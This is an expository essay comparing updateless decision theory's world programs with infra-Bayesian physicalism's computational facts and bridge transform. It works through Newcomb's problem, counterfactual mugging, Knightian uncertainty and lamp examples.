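# Updateless decision theory's world programs and infra-Bayesian physicalism's computational facts: two accounts of what an agent cares about

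## Agents that care about computations

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In the textbook version, the agent assigns a number to each possible outcome, weights the numbers by probability, and chooses the act with the highest expected total. This version doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, so it leaves open what the agent can care about.

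Updateless decision theory and infra-Bayesian physicalism both take the unusual view that an agent's preferences are about computations. Updateless decision theory goes back to Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, sets out the theory of the same name. Both theories rely on ideas from computing and the study of uncertainty, and their disagreement is hard to understand without those ideas.

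### Programs, outputs and histories

A program is a finite list of instructions. Its output is what it returns at the end, and its execution history is the record of every step in the run. For example, one program might start from 1, double it ten times and print the result, while another counts up from 0 to 1,024 and prints the last number. Both print 1,024, but the first program's history has ten doublings and the second's has 1,024 increments.

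If two programs calculate the same number in different ways, hardly anyone would mind which one ran. But suppose two programs each simulate a town for a century and print its population in the last year. Both might print 4,000, though only one town went through a famine. Anyone who cares about the townspeople cares about the history, so Dai's agent has preferences over execution histories. Kosoy and Appel use only outputs. This loses less than one might expect, because a step inside one program's run is the output of some other program. One example of a computation in Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later extension of their theory, is the colour of one square after a million steps of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by a fixed rule.

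An agent can itself be a program. Dai writes it as S, which takes a string X holding all its memories and sensory data and returns a string Y, its decision. In both theories the agent also has access to its own source code. This is easy to arrange for a program, using a technique called quining. The programmer writes the program in two halves, a block of text and instructions that print the block twice, once as quoted text and once as code. If the block is a copy of the instructions, the printout is the whole program. A program that can print its own text can also reason about it. Humans have no such access to themselves, so both theories describe an idealised agent.

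An agent can have a program's code without knowing what the code will return. Consider the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. A short program computes it, and the program's text fully determines the answer, but nobody knows the answer because no computer would last long enough to finish the run. A sensible bettor would give each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires probability one for the true answer and zero for the nine that contradict arithmetic. Uncertainty about what a fully specified computation outputs is called logical uncertainty. An agent that is still deliberating has this uncertainty about itself, since it has all of S but does not yet know what S returns on the present input. Dai called handling logical uncertainty an open problem and assumed a subroutine that somehow supplies the probabilities.

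Dai's agent maximises a utility, and Kosoy and Appel's minimises a loss. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed. An outcome with utility 7 has loss −7, so the act with the highest expected utility has the lowest expected loss. Kosoy and Appel describe their choice as purely notational, and Appel first wrote most of the proofs with utilities. The worst case is the smallest utility, which corresponds to the largest loss.

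### The agent that values only what it sees

Most mathematical models of a learning agent sharply separate the agent from its environment, meaning everything else. The agent acts on the environment and receives observations from it. Kosoy and Appel call this the Cartesian framework, and their main example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and favours the simple ones. A Cartesian agent's utility is ordinarily a function only of its own sequence of actions and observations.

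People do not seem to care only about their own actions and observations. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy tells Daniel Filan that she can care about a person's suffering without seeing the person. The Cartesian agent has trouble with this. Suppose a donor pays every month for the medicine of a boy in another country, whom she will never meet, and receives only receipts. In one world the medicine arrives. In another, a clerk steals the money and sends her the same receipts. Her actions and observations are identical in the two worlds, so any function of them alone gives both worlds the same value. The donor would say the second world is far worse.

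An obvious repair is to have the agent value each sequence of observations by how well the boy is likely to be, given that sequence. I think this is a reasonable goal, and Ogren grants that work on unobserved rewards for Cartesian agents has made substantial progress. But the repair needs a hypothesis that includes the boy and a statement of what in that hypothesis counts as his being well. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses predict its own observations, so they need not include the boy.

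Physics does contain him, but its laws do not refer to any observer, so on their own they do not predict what any particular agent will see. Predicting that requires what Kosoy and Appel call bridge rules, which specify where the agent is in the universe, translate fundamental quantities such as a quantum wavefunction into the agent's observations (the pixel values of a camera, say), and translate its actions back into physical events. The donor's case also needs a translation from the wavefunction to the boy's health. Kosoy and Appel consider a map of that sort, from physical states to the things an agent values, and conclude that it is essentially another bridge rule, with the same defects.

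The defects come from the way such agents weigh hypotheses. An agent that follows Occam's razor gives less prior weight to hypotheses with longer descriptions, and bridge rules are long. Kosoy and Appel suspect that they are longer than the laws of physics. Bridge rules also distort which hypotheses look simple. Kosoy gives the example of a towel thrown over an agent's camera. "When every pixel goes black, the fine-structure constant changes" is a short addition to a hypothesis about pixels, so a Cartesian agent has to take it fairly seriously. The same claim would be an extremely long addition to the laws of physics, because it would have to single out one camera among all the matter in the universe.

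Kosoy and Appel consider the objection that having to learn a bridge rule is only a small handicap. The rule might take a few thousand bits to write down, and an ideal learner makes up for a thousand bits of ignorance after roughly a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. They answer that practical learners lose much more. Their example is an agent that must guess an n-digit password and is rewarded only when it is right. Each further digit adds little to the password's description but multiplies the number of possible guesses by ten. The example makes the worry plausible but does not show that bridge rules behave like passwords, and the 2021 article contains no proof that an agent without them learns faster.

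### Computations as the things that matter

Computationalism here means the view that value attaches to computations, whatever physical thing carries them out. On this view, the boy's life is a very large computation. The donor wants it to go one way rather than another, and she does not need an opinion about whether quarks or strings underlie it. In Ogren's metaphysical version, which also covers existence, a thing's existence consists in the right computation running somewhere in the universe, by whatever means.

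Dai reaches this view differently from Kosoy and Appel. He starts with an agent that has preferences about abstract programs, and he anticipates the objection that people care about the physical world. He answers by treating the physical universe as a program too, one that calls S as a subroutine wherever the agent makes a decision. Preferences about the universe then become preferences about how that program runs. He admits that translating them faithfully is a major open problem. The donor's difficulty therefore remains, since someone must still say which features of the run amount to a healthy boy. Kosoy and Appel start from physics and ask what a loss function could depend on, given that different hypotheses describe the physical world in different terms, such as particles or fields. They answer that value belongs to "the computations realized by physical processes", and the list of possible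 computations stays the same when the physics changes.

Selfish preferences are a special case. An agent that cares only about its own experiences cares about one computation, its own source code, and about the inputs on which that code runs. Kosoy and Appel distinguish an agent that maximises its own happiness from one that maximises Alice's. Only the first needs a loss function that refers to its own code. Preferences over computations also make agents easier to compare, because they share a common domain. The donor and her brother may both want the boy to be well, but they receive different inputs, so as Cartesian agents they have utility functions over different sets of sequences, and it is awkward to say that they want the same thing.

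Kosoy and Appel's agent cannot prefer a thing to a perfect simulation of it. Filan asked Kosoy about two worlds, one that runs on quantum mechanics and simulates a classical universe, and one that runs on classical mechanics and simulates a quantum universe. She agreed that the agent's loss function could hardly differ between them. Some readers will take this as a refutation. Kosoy says that one may find it objectionable, or liberating because questions about whether we live in a simulation stop mattering. Dai's agent is less constrained, because it may care about one program and be indifferent to a copy of it running inside another.

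### Beliefs without a single probability

Kosoy and Appel's agent also has beliefs that need not settle on a single probability, since sometimes an agent has no good reason to choose one. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduces it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People asked to price a bet that pays $100 on a given colour usually value red and black equally within each urn, but they value either colour less when the ball comes from the unknown urn. No single probability explains this. If red has probability q, the bet on red is worth $100q and the bet on black $100(1 − q). These add up to $100, so the two bets cannot both be worth less than $50.

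A set of probabilities explains it if the agent judges each act by the probability in the set that is worst for that act. Suppose the share of red balls in an urn is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the agent loses 10 if it draws red and nothing if it draws black. For a share p, the expected loss is 10p, so the worst case is 6, and the agent would pay 5 to avoid the draw. An agent that used the midpoint, 0.4, as its probability would expect to lose only 4 and would draw. If the agent instead loses 10 when it draws black, the expected loss is 10(1 − p), and the worst case, at p = 0.2, is 8. The two worst cases add up to 14, whereas the two expected losses under any single probability add up to 10. The same pattern appears in Ellsberg's urns.

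Planning for the worst guarantees that the expected loss will not exceed 6 for any true share in the range. Averaging over the range would lose this guarantee because, as Kosoy explained to Filan, the average is just another single probability and may be wrong. In Kosoy's account, the adversary in the calculation is only a mathematical way to express caution about uncertainty that the agent cannot quantify. The agent can still use ordinary probabilities for the rest, so it can be cautious about an urn while giving a fair coin a one-half chance of landing heads.

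Kosoy and Appel apply this to logical uncertainty. Dai's agent assigns probabilities to the ways a program might run, while theirs can have Knightian uncertainty about a program's output, including its own.

That last point matters most when something in the world depends on the agent's program before the agent acts. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and known through Robert Nozick's 1969 paper. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the version used here. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or that box together with a transparent one, which holds a thousand dollars. A highly accurate predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The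 agent knows all this when it chooses.

If the predictor made its forecast by running the agent's source code, the computation that outputs the agent's choice runs twice, once in the predictor and once when the agent faces the boxes. Dai's theory and Kosoy and Appel's both treat the choice as one output with two effects.

The two accounts differ over whether an agent that values computations cares about how a fixed list of programs runs or about which programs the universe runs. Dai's agent starts with a list of programs and a utility function over their execution histories. If the donor were such an agent, some program on her list would contain the boy, and she would want it to run in the way that keeps him well. Kosoy and Appel's agent has no such list. It has beliefs about the physical universe and about what programs output, and an operation called the bridge transform derives from these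 a belief about which programs the universe is running. If the donor were one of their agents, she would want the universe to be running the boy's healthy life.

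## A fixed list of programs: updateless decision theory

Dai's agent is a program S, so its only decision is what to return on the input X it has just received. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai therefore asks what would follow if S returned the string Y on X rather than another string Z.

The most direct effects are on programs that call S as a subroutine. If a program P runs S on X, it receives Y, which may change the rest of its run. An agent that knows P's code can work out these changes, which Dai calls the computational consequences of Y. Programs that never call S can depend on it too. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem cannot run the agent's code on its own machine and rewrites it in another language. The rewritten program returns whatever S returns, so the agent's choice also determines what the rewritten program does. Dai calls effects of this wider kind logical consequences.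 They also cover programs related to S more loosely, such as one that always returns the first bit of S's output or one that agrees with S only on some inputs.

### The algorithm

Before S runs, the programmer writes into it a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U. The programs on the list are the ones the agent cares about, called its world programs. Each stands for a way the world might be and usually contains S. U takes one execution history for each program (E1 for P1, E2 for P2 and so on) and returns a single number for the whole collection.

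When X arrives, S goes through its possible outputs one at a time. For each output Y it consults the subroutine that Dai calls mathematical intuition, which looks inside the programs and assigns a probability to every way the whole list might run if S returned Y on X. Dai writes this distribution as P_Y. The expected utility of Y is

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, …) × U(E1, E2, E3, …),

where the sum runs over all possible collections of histories. S returns the output with the highest total. Dai describes a brute-force search only to keep things simple, and he expects a real agent to find the best output by some cleverer method.

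In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister restates the algorithm and specifies more carefully what the programmer must supply. Mathematical intuition becomes a function M(X, Y, E), where E is a collection of histories, and for every X and Y its values over all E must add up to one. McAllister imposes almost no other conditions. He believes that Dai generally imagines a subroutine with full access to the programs' source code, but he notes that the agent only has to know enough about the programs to assign the probabilities.

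U often has a simpler form. If what the agent wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another, Dai can replace U with a probability distribution over the programs and a separate utility function for each program's history. The agent then adds up the utilities of the histories, each multiplied by its program's probability. But some preferences don't fit this form. Suppose an agent only wants a certain poem to survive in at least one of two worlds. The poem's survival in the second world then matters a great deal if the first world has lost it, and not at all if the first world has kept it. A weighted sum would give survival in the second world the same value in both cases. The general U can express this preference, so it is broader than ordinary expected utility over possible worlds.

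In some later versions the world program takes no input and simply returns a utility, so that U no longer appears separately.

### Choosing a whole policy

In 2010 Dai found a problem that his algorithm could not reliably solve. It involves Omega, the usual name in these puzzles for a powerful and trustworthy being that predicts people very accurately. Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, both get nothing.

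Copy 1 has to work out what S(1) = A implies about S(2). If its mathematical intuition is that the other copy will do the same, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy also chooses B, and both options look worthless. If its intuition is instead that the other copy will do the opposite, A and B look equally good, and copy 1 breaks the tie by taking A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A. Either way the copies can end up with nothing, even though the obvious solution is for copy 1 to take A and copy 2 to take B.

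Dai's repair is to have the agent choose a policy, which here means a complete map from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the programmer supplies a set of candidate maps f, and mathematical intuition becomes M(f, E), the probability that the programs run as E if S implements f. The agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for every candidate, finds the best one, f*, and returns f*(X). The copies have four policies to consider. Two of them give both copies the same letter and earn nothing, while the other two give them different letters and earn $20 between them. The tie between the two good policies does no harm this time. Both copies run the same calculation with the same tie-breaking rule, so they settle on the same policy, and each then looks up its own entry. Because the calculation does not use the input at all, McAllister remarks, an agent that remembers f* never has to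 repeat it.

Choosing among whole policies requires a much larger search. An agent with two possible inputs and two outputs has four policies, but an agent with ten on-off sensors has 1,024 possible inputs, so even with only two outputs it has 2^1024 policies.

The original algorithm can collect the $20 if it is given a better intuition. McAllister's conditions allow one on which copy 1 is certain that copy 2 returns B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 returns A. But whoever builds this agent must first solve the puzzle and put the answer in by hand, whereas an agent that compares policies finds the answer itself. Dai was less hopeful about agents with different code and different preferences. He suspected that reasoning about logical links could not in general lead such agents to a fair outcome, since it had not been enough even for one agent and its copy.

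### What it means for the list to be fixed

The theory is called updateless because the list and U do not change as inputs arrive, so Dai's agent neither deletes programs nor rescales weights. A textbook agent instead uses Bayesian updating, which sets the probability of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one.

In everyday cases this makes no difference to what the agent does. Suppose a farm's computer has two world programs, each with a weight of one half. In one, the river floods and a gauge sends the computer the input "high". In the other, the river stays down and the gauge sends "low". Moving the sheep to the hill is worth 8 in either case, and leaving them is worth 10 if the river stays down and 0 if it floods. On "low", the computer leaves them. On "high", a Bayesian computer deletes the dry program and compares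 8 for moving the sheep with 0 for leaving them. Dai's computer keeps the dry program and compares 4 + 5 = 9 with 0 + 5 = 5. Both computers move the sheep, because the dry program adds half of 10 to both options and the flood program's weight of one half only shrinks the gap from 8 to 4.

Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. His program draws all ten, calls S before each draw to get a probability of red, and scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour drawn. The program's argument n runs from 1 to 3,628,800, the number of orders in which the ten balls can come out. If the first ball is red, S receives the history "red", and its answer affects only the 1,814,400 orders that begin with a red ball. The second ball is also red in 806,400 of those. The average logarithmic score is highest when the stated probability equals the true share,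 so S's best answer is 4/9. A Bayesian who starts with ten equally likely balls and updates on the first draw gives the same answer. Dai's agent reaches it by choosing the policy that scores best on average over all the orders, without revising its beliefs about the urn.

In both examples, the agreement depends on the assumption that the runs in which S receives a different input go the same way whatever S returns on this one. Dai says the agent can safely ignore a program only if it never calls S on the present input and is logically independent of S's output on that input. A program that contains a predictor can meet the first condition but fail the second.

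### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case is counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

Dai models this as a single short program that takes the coin as its argument. The agent starts with a balance of 100. On heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S gives the money. On tails, it runs a subroutine that predicts what S would return on "heads", instead of running S directly, and adds 10,000 if the subroutine predicts that S gives the money. Utility equals the final balance, and each side of the coin has a weight of one half. With a perfect predictor, the balances are as follows:

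| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S pays on "heads" | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| S refuses on "heads" | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that updates on having seen heads considers only the heads column, where it ends up with 100 if it refuses and nothing if it pays, so it refuses. Dai's agent compares the averages and pays. The original algorithm and the repaired one give the same result here because the program runs S on only one input.

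Omega doesn't need to be a perfect predictor. Dai says only that paying must make Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and q the probability that it does so if S refuses. With Dai's numbers, S averages 50 + 5,000p by paying and 100 + 5,000q by refusing, so paying is better whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.01.

The obvious objection is that the agent knows the coin landed heads and that no $10,000 is coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose unpublished timeless decision theory had prompted Dai's post, acknowledged the difficulty in the comments. He wrote that once you have seen the coin, the probability of heads is no longer one half, so the answer you compute then will differ from the one you would have wanted beforehand. He added that he did not yet know how to handle the case.

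Dai argued for paying by considering the programmer who writes the agent. With unlimited time, the programmer could write a giant table listing the best output for every input the agent might receive. Before the toss, a table with "give $100" next to "heads" has the higher expected value, so the programmer would write that entry and would want to correct an agent that refuses. This is a good argument when Omega makes its prediction after the programmer has finished. It is weaker when Omega predicted earlier, because a programmer who considers only what the table can cause would reason that no entry can change a prediction already made. Dai conceded in the comments that an agent built to carry out such a programmer's wishes would then refuse. His updateless agent pays in both cases, since the program above does not represent when Omega made its prediction. The table therefore does not fully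 justify the updateless answer, which also requires accepting that the link between S and the predictor matters whichever came first.

The answer also depends on the other programs on the list. Suppose a second program has the same weight, and in it a contrary being asks for $100 on heads and pays $10,000 on tails to agents that would have refused. Averaged over both programs, paying yields 2,550 and refusing yields 2,600. The agent should keep its money, because the two rewards cancel and only the cost of paying remains. A real input would contain all the agent's memories, including whatever convinced it that it was dealing with Omega, so the contrary being would matter only in programs that give S exactly the same memories. Paying is better only if those programs have less weight than the ones with an honest Omega, and the algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

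### Weights as degrees of caring

An agent that pays $100 on heads does so for the sake of a run in which the coin lands tails. That run has a weight of one half, but once the agent has seen heads, its degree of belief that the coin landed tails should be close to zero. The weight can hardly be the agent's present degree of belief, so it needs another interpretation.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers four views of what such weights might mean. The mainstream view is that only one possible world is real and that probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. Dai objects that we know nothing about whatever process made one world real, so we have no basis for assigning the numbers before we have observed anything. The second view is that all possible worlds are real and that probabilities are beliefs about which one we are in. He says that before any observation there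 is no reason to favour one world over another, yet the weights cannot all be equal, because equal weights cannot add up to one if there are infinitely many worlds. The third view, that some worlds are more real than others, seems to him just as arbitrary. The fourth is that all possible worlds are real and the weights express how much the agent cares about each of them.

He leans towards this last reading. The weights are still arbitrary, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values. The reading also suits updateless decision theory, because seeing heads gives the agent no reason to stop caring about the tails run. And it fits the calculation, in which weights only appear multiplied by utilities. For example, one agent might give two programs weights of 0.5 each and count a dollar as worth 1 in both. Another might give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and count a dollar as worth 0.625 in the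 first and 2.5 in the second. For both agents, a dollar in either program then contributes 0.5, so they always make the same choices, and those choices can't show which agent has the right probabilities.

A commenter on the post concluded that if the weights are a matter of taste, then a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste, and anyone might as well care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that choosing the initial weights is a job for moral philosophy, as choosing a utility function already is. But believing something does not make it true, he said, and given a set of weights, some decisions serve them and others don't. He added that most people do not care only about worlds where things turn out well. To show this, he asked whether the commenter, given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets.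 If not, the commenter already cares more about simple worlds, in which lottery tickets mostly lose.

The commenter thought this a good point. It shows that the caring reading need not lead to wishful thinking, but it gives less reason to prefer that reading, because someone who believes that the world is probably simple would also avoid the lottery. Dai concedes that the caring reading might just add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values". The user who wrote *What does probability really mean* on LessWrong had the impression that the reading had become common there by 2022, and had reservations about it.

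### The universe as one more program

The physical universe is one more program on the list, P. On receiving X, the agent finds every place where P calls S on X and chooses the output that gives the best run of P as a whole. If the universe is large enough to contain two copies of the agent in distant galaxies with identical memories and sensations, P calls S on X twice, and one decision sets the output of both calls. Dai says the universe need not be computable and could be any mathematical object with S embedded in it. He speaks of programs only for convenience.

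Nobody knows which program the universe is, so the programmer has to state preferences for every program it might be. Uncertainty about the laws of nature then becomes a set of weights on the list of programs. Dai's default is to include all of mathematics in the list. He takes this from the physicist Max Tegmark, who proposed a Level IV multiverse in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai starts there because we cannot rule out that Tegmark is right, and because we may have preferences about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. He said in the comments that the whole idea had come to him from Tegmark's multiverse, since if every structure exists, a choice can only have logical consequences.

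A list of programs is then too narrow, so Dai suggests a utility function over combinations of sentences in a formal set theory. One such sentence might be "program P returns 1 on the input 7". The agent "optimizes" all of mathematics in a limited sense. It can affect only the parts that depend logically on its own output, and can take account only of those it can reason about. It can't affect, for example, whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two.

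### What Dai leaves open

Dai's algorithm relies on mathematical intuition at every step, and he told Yudkowsky that the proposal had "huge gaps". He was not sure that maximising expected utility made sense for logical uncertainty, and he called it a temporary placeholder in the post. One difficulty is that P_Y has to cover outputs that S does not end up returning.

Counterfactual mugging remains a puzzle if Omega replaces the coin with an unknown binary digit of pi, as a commenter pointed out. The list now needs only one program, which computes the digit and then proceeds as before. An agent whose intuition gives each value of the digit a probability of one half reasons as it did with the coin, and pays. But suppose the agent calculates the digit before it answers and finds that it counts as heads. If its intuition now gives tails a probability of zero, paying is worth 0 and refusing is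 worth 100, so it refuses. Keeping the list fixed stops the agent from discarding programs because of what it has observed, but the agent can still discard execution histories because of what it has proved, and Dai's rules do not settle whether it should.

The other open problem is how to translate physical preferences faithfully. The programmer has to write a utility function over the entire execution history of a physical universe, but people's preferences are about things like children and pain. A history written in terms of particles and one written in terms of fields would need different utility functions, and if the list contains both histories, the programmer has to supply both functions from the start. Making all of mathematics the default extends the task to structures nobody has ever had a preference about. Dai describes this general problem as mapping fuzzy human preferences onto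 well-defined preferences over mathematical objects.

If what matters about the donor's boy is a computation, the programmer also needs a rule for deciding when the particles in P are carrying it out, and Dai does not give one.

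## When a universe counts as running a program

Kosoy and Appel's rule is to compare how a universe would look under each possible output of a program. Suppose a computer in a locked room runs a long calculation that returns 0 or 1, and a lamp in the corridor comes on if the answer is 0. A passer-by who doesn't know the answer can still work out that the lamp would be on if the answer were 0 and off if it were 1. Because the corridor would look different in the two cases, something in the building must be carrying out the calculation. If the whole building would look the same on either answer, nothing in it depends on the calculation, and the passer-by has no reason to think the calculation is running.

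Kosoy gave Filan the same rule for universes, that a universe runs a program if it would look different had the program's output been different. If no physical state is possible under both outputs, the program certainly runs. If the sets of possible states partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program runs.

An agent can use this rule to find itself in a universe. Suppose it wonders whether a theory of physics implies that it will see a red room. It knows its own code, so it can first suppose that the code, given the sight of a red room, returns "raise the left hand", and then suppose that it returns "raise the right hand". If the physical universe differs between the two suppositions, the universe runs the agent's code on that input, which means the agent sees a red room. Kosoy's agent uses this test instead of a bridge rule.

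### The physicalist hypothesis

To make the rule exact, Kosoy and Appel fix a finite set R of programs and a finite set Σ of possible outputs. A computational universe is a function y that gives every program in R an output, and Γ is the set of all such functions. For ten programs that each return 0 or 1, Γ has 1,024 elements. If all ten programs halt, one element is correct and the other 1,023 each contain at least one wrong output. Γ includes the wrong ones because the agent has not run the programs and cannot tell which element is correct.

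Some programs never halt, so they have no correct output. Kosoy told Filan that this worried her and Appel at first, but they then saw that it does no harm. Every computational universe can still assign such a program an output, because no physical event will ever contradict it.

The physical side of a hypothesis is a finite set Φ, whose elements are histories of the universe across all of time and space. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives, as one example, the set of all conceivable histories of a grid of on-off cells over a fixed number of steps. Φ lists possibilities without building in any laws, so most of those histories break whatever rule the grid follows. Each hypothesis may have its own Φ.

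The laws enter the theory through Θ, a joint belief about Γ and Φ. If the grid obeys a certain rule, a history in which the corner cell is on at step 1,000 is incompatible with a computational universe in which the program that calculates that cell returns "off". Kosoy gives the example of a number about to appear on a computer screen. Someone who started the program may know neither its output nor what the screen will show, but still know that the two will match. She calls such a link entanglement (unrelated to quantum entanglement) and told Filan that the theory would not work without it. The agent's designer doesn't have to list the links, because the agent starts with a broad prior that covers many possible links and narrows it down with evidence.

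Θ is imprecise, so it is a set. Work on imprecise beliefs usually uses what Aryal and colleagues call a credal set, a set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its own limits) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). The members of Θ are slightly more general objects that Kosoy and Appel call contributions. A contribution θ assigns a nonnegative number to each pair (y, x) of a computational universe and a physical state. The numbers add up to at most 1, so a contribution is a probability distribution that may be missing some of its probability.

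Θ must be non-empty, closed, convex and downward closed. The last condition means that if Θ contains θ, it also contains every contribution that is nowhere larger than θ. Kosoy and Appel call such a set a homogeneous ultracontribution. If at least one member has a total mass of exactly 1, they call it a homogeneous ultradistribution, and they require every physicalist hypothesis to be one. The expected value of a loss f under Θ is the worst case over its members,

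Θ(f) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(y, x) f(y, x).

Missing mass adds nothing to this sum. If the loss is 10 in one case and 4 in another, the distribution that gives each case 0.5 has an expected loss of 7, while the contribution that keeps only the first case's 0.5 has an expected loss of 5. As long as losses are never negative, the smaller contributions can't change the worst case. Kosoy and Appel need them because their definition depends on whether a contribution stays in Θ after some of its mass is removed. In the equivalent version with utilities between 0 and 1, missing mass becomes a constant added to the expected utility. The agents that Aryal and colleagues study also have such a term, which is one way their method goes beyond plain credal sets.

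Many hypotheses combine total uncertainty about a program's output with definite probabilities for physics given each output. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses a hypothesis of this kind for a toy quantum universe. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. For each policy, the Born rule of quantum mechanics gives the probabilities of the possible results for each quantity that someone could measure.

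### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns Θ into Br(Θ), a belief about triples (y, α, x). The set α, called the manifest facts, contains the computational universes that the physical state does not rule out.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates α with the calculation 7 × 9. If every computational universe in α gives 63, the physical universe has carried out the calculation somewhere. If one member of α gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has entered the calculation into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 rectangle.

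With several programs, α can also hold information that a list of running programs leaves out. Take two programs that each return 0 or 1, and write 01 for the computational universe in which the first returns 0 and the second returns 1. If α = {00, 01}, the first program runs and returns 0, and the second does not run. If α = {00, 11}, the physical facts determine that the two outputs agree but do not determine either output. Kosoy and Appel therefore regard α as the exact record and a list of running programs as an approximation to it.

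Definition 1.1 of their article says which contributions ω on triples belong to Br(Θ). There are two conditions:

1. ω gives mass only to triples (y, α, x) in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id)∗ ω belongs to Θ.

The first condition, consistency, is that the correct computational universe must be among those the physical state leaves open, because physical facts can't rule out true computational facts.

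The second condition is easiest to read from right to left. The operation (s × id)∗ moves the mass on each triple (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x), which changes the true computational universe but not the manifest facts or the physical state. Then χ deletes the mass on every triple whose new computational universe lies outside its α. Finally, pr sums over α, and the resulting contribution on pairs (y, x) must belong to Θ.

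Suppose α is everything that physics determines about computation. If we replace the true computational universe with any other member of α and leave everything physical unchanged, the agent's beliefs should still allow the result. If they don't, physics determines more than α includes, and ω fails. The deletion excludes replacements that lead outside α, because they contradict a manifest fact.

The function s can also be the identity, in which case condition 2 requires that ω, with α ignored, belong to Θ. Conversely, by Proposition 2.1, every member of Θ comes from some member of Br(Θ) in this way. The transform therefore attaches manifest facts to the agent's beliefs about outputs and physics without changing those beliefs.

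Kosoy and Appel offer this reading as an intuition. They say that it did not originally motivate the definition, and that most of the justification comes from the transform's mathematical properties. Whether the definition matches what people ordinarily mean by running a program is therefore a separate question from whether it has good mathematical properties.

### One program and a lamp

Suppose R contains a single program that returns 0 or 1. Then Γ = {0, 1}, and α can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. The program runs only in the first two cases. Of the four functions s, one leaves both outputs alone, one swaps them, one sends both to 0 and one sends both to 1. The physical state is whether a lamp is lit or dark.

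**(a) The lamp records the output.** It is lit if the program returns 0 and dark if it returns 1. The agent has no idea which, so Θ contains every contribution on the two pairs (0, lit) and (1, dark). A candidate ω with some mass on (0, {0, 1}, lit), a triple in which the program isn't running, fails. The function that sends both outputs to 1 moves this mass to (1, {0, 1}, lit), where it survives because 1 is in {0, 1}. Ignoring α then leaves mass on (1, lit), where no member of Θ has any. If the mass is on (0, {0}, lit) instead, the same function moves it to (1, {0}, lit), where the deletion removes it because 1 is not in {0}. Nothing remains, and Θ contains the empty contribution, so ω passes. With this lamp, then, the program has to be running.

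Proposition 2.7 generalises this. If no member of Θ gives any mass to the pair (y′, x), then y′ is never in α when the physical state is x.

**(b) The lamp doesn't depend on the output.** The lamp is on a timer and is lit with probability 0.4 whatever the program returns. Suppose ω puts all its mass on output 0 and α = {0, 1}, with 0.4 on lit and 0.6 on dark. If s sends 0 to 1, all the mass moves to output 1 and the lamp's odds stay the same. This is one of the agent's possibilities, so ω passes, and the program may not be running. The transform also accepts α = {0} and α = {1}, so it doesn't rule out that the program is running, even though the lamp gives no evidence about it.

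**(c) The lamp is a noisy record.** It is lit with probability 0.7 if the program returns 0 and with probability 0.2 if it returns 1. The lamp can be lit or unlit under either output, so Proposition 2.7 rules out nothing, and the answer depends on the probabilities.

| | Lit | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Program returns 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Program returns 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.3 |

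Θ contains every mixture of the two rows and everything smaller than such a mixture. No member of Θ gives more than 0.2 to the pair (1, lit) or more than 0.3 to the pair (0, dark).

Let ω be any element of Br(Θ). The function that sends both outputs to 1 moves all of ω's mass on α = {0, 1} with the lamp lit to (1, lit), so that mass can't exceed 0.2. The function that sends both outputs to 0 moves all of ω's mass on α = {0, 1} with the lamp dark to (0, dark), so that mass can't exceed 0.3. The program is therefore unrealized with probability at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

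Some ω reaches this limit. Suppose the program returns 0, and let ω put mass 0.2 on α = {0, 1} with the lamp lit, 0.3 on α = {0, 1} with the lamp dark, and 0.5 on α = {0} with the lamp lit. If s maps 0 to itself, the mass on output 0 is 0.7 for lit and 0.3 for dark, as in the first row of the table. If s sends 0 to 1, the deletion removes the 0.5, leaving 0.2 for lit and 0.3 for dark on output 1. Neither number exceeds the corresponding entry in the second row, so this contribution also belongs to Θ, although half its mass is gone.

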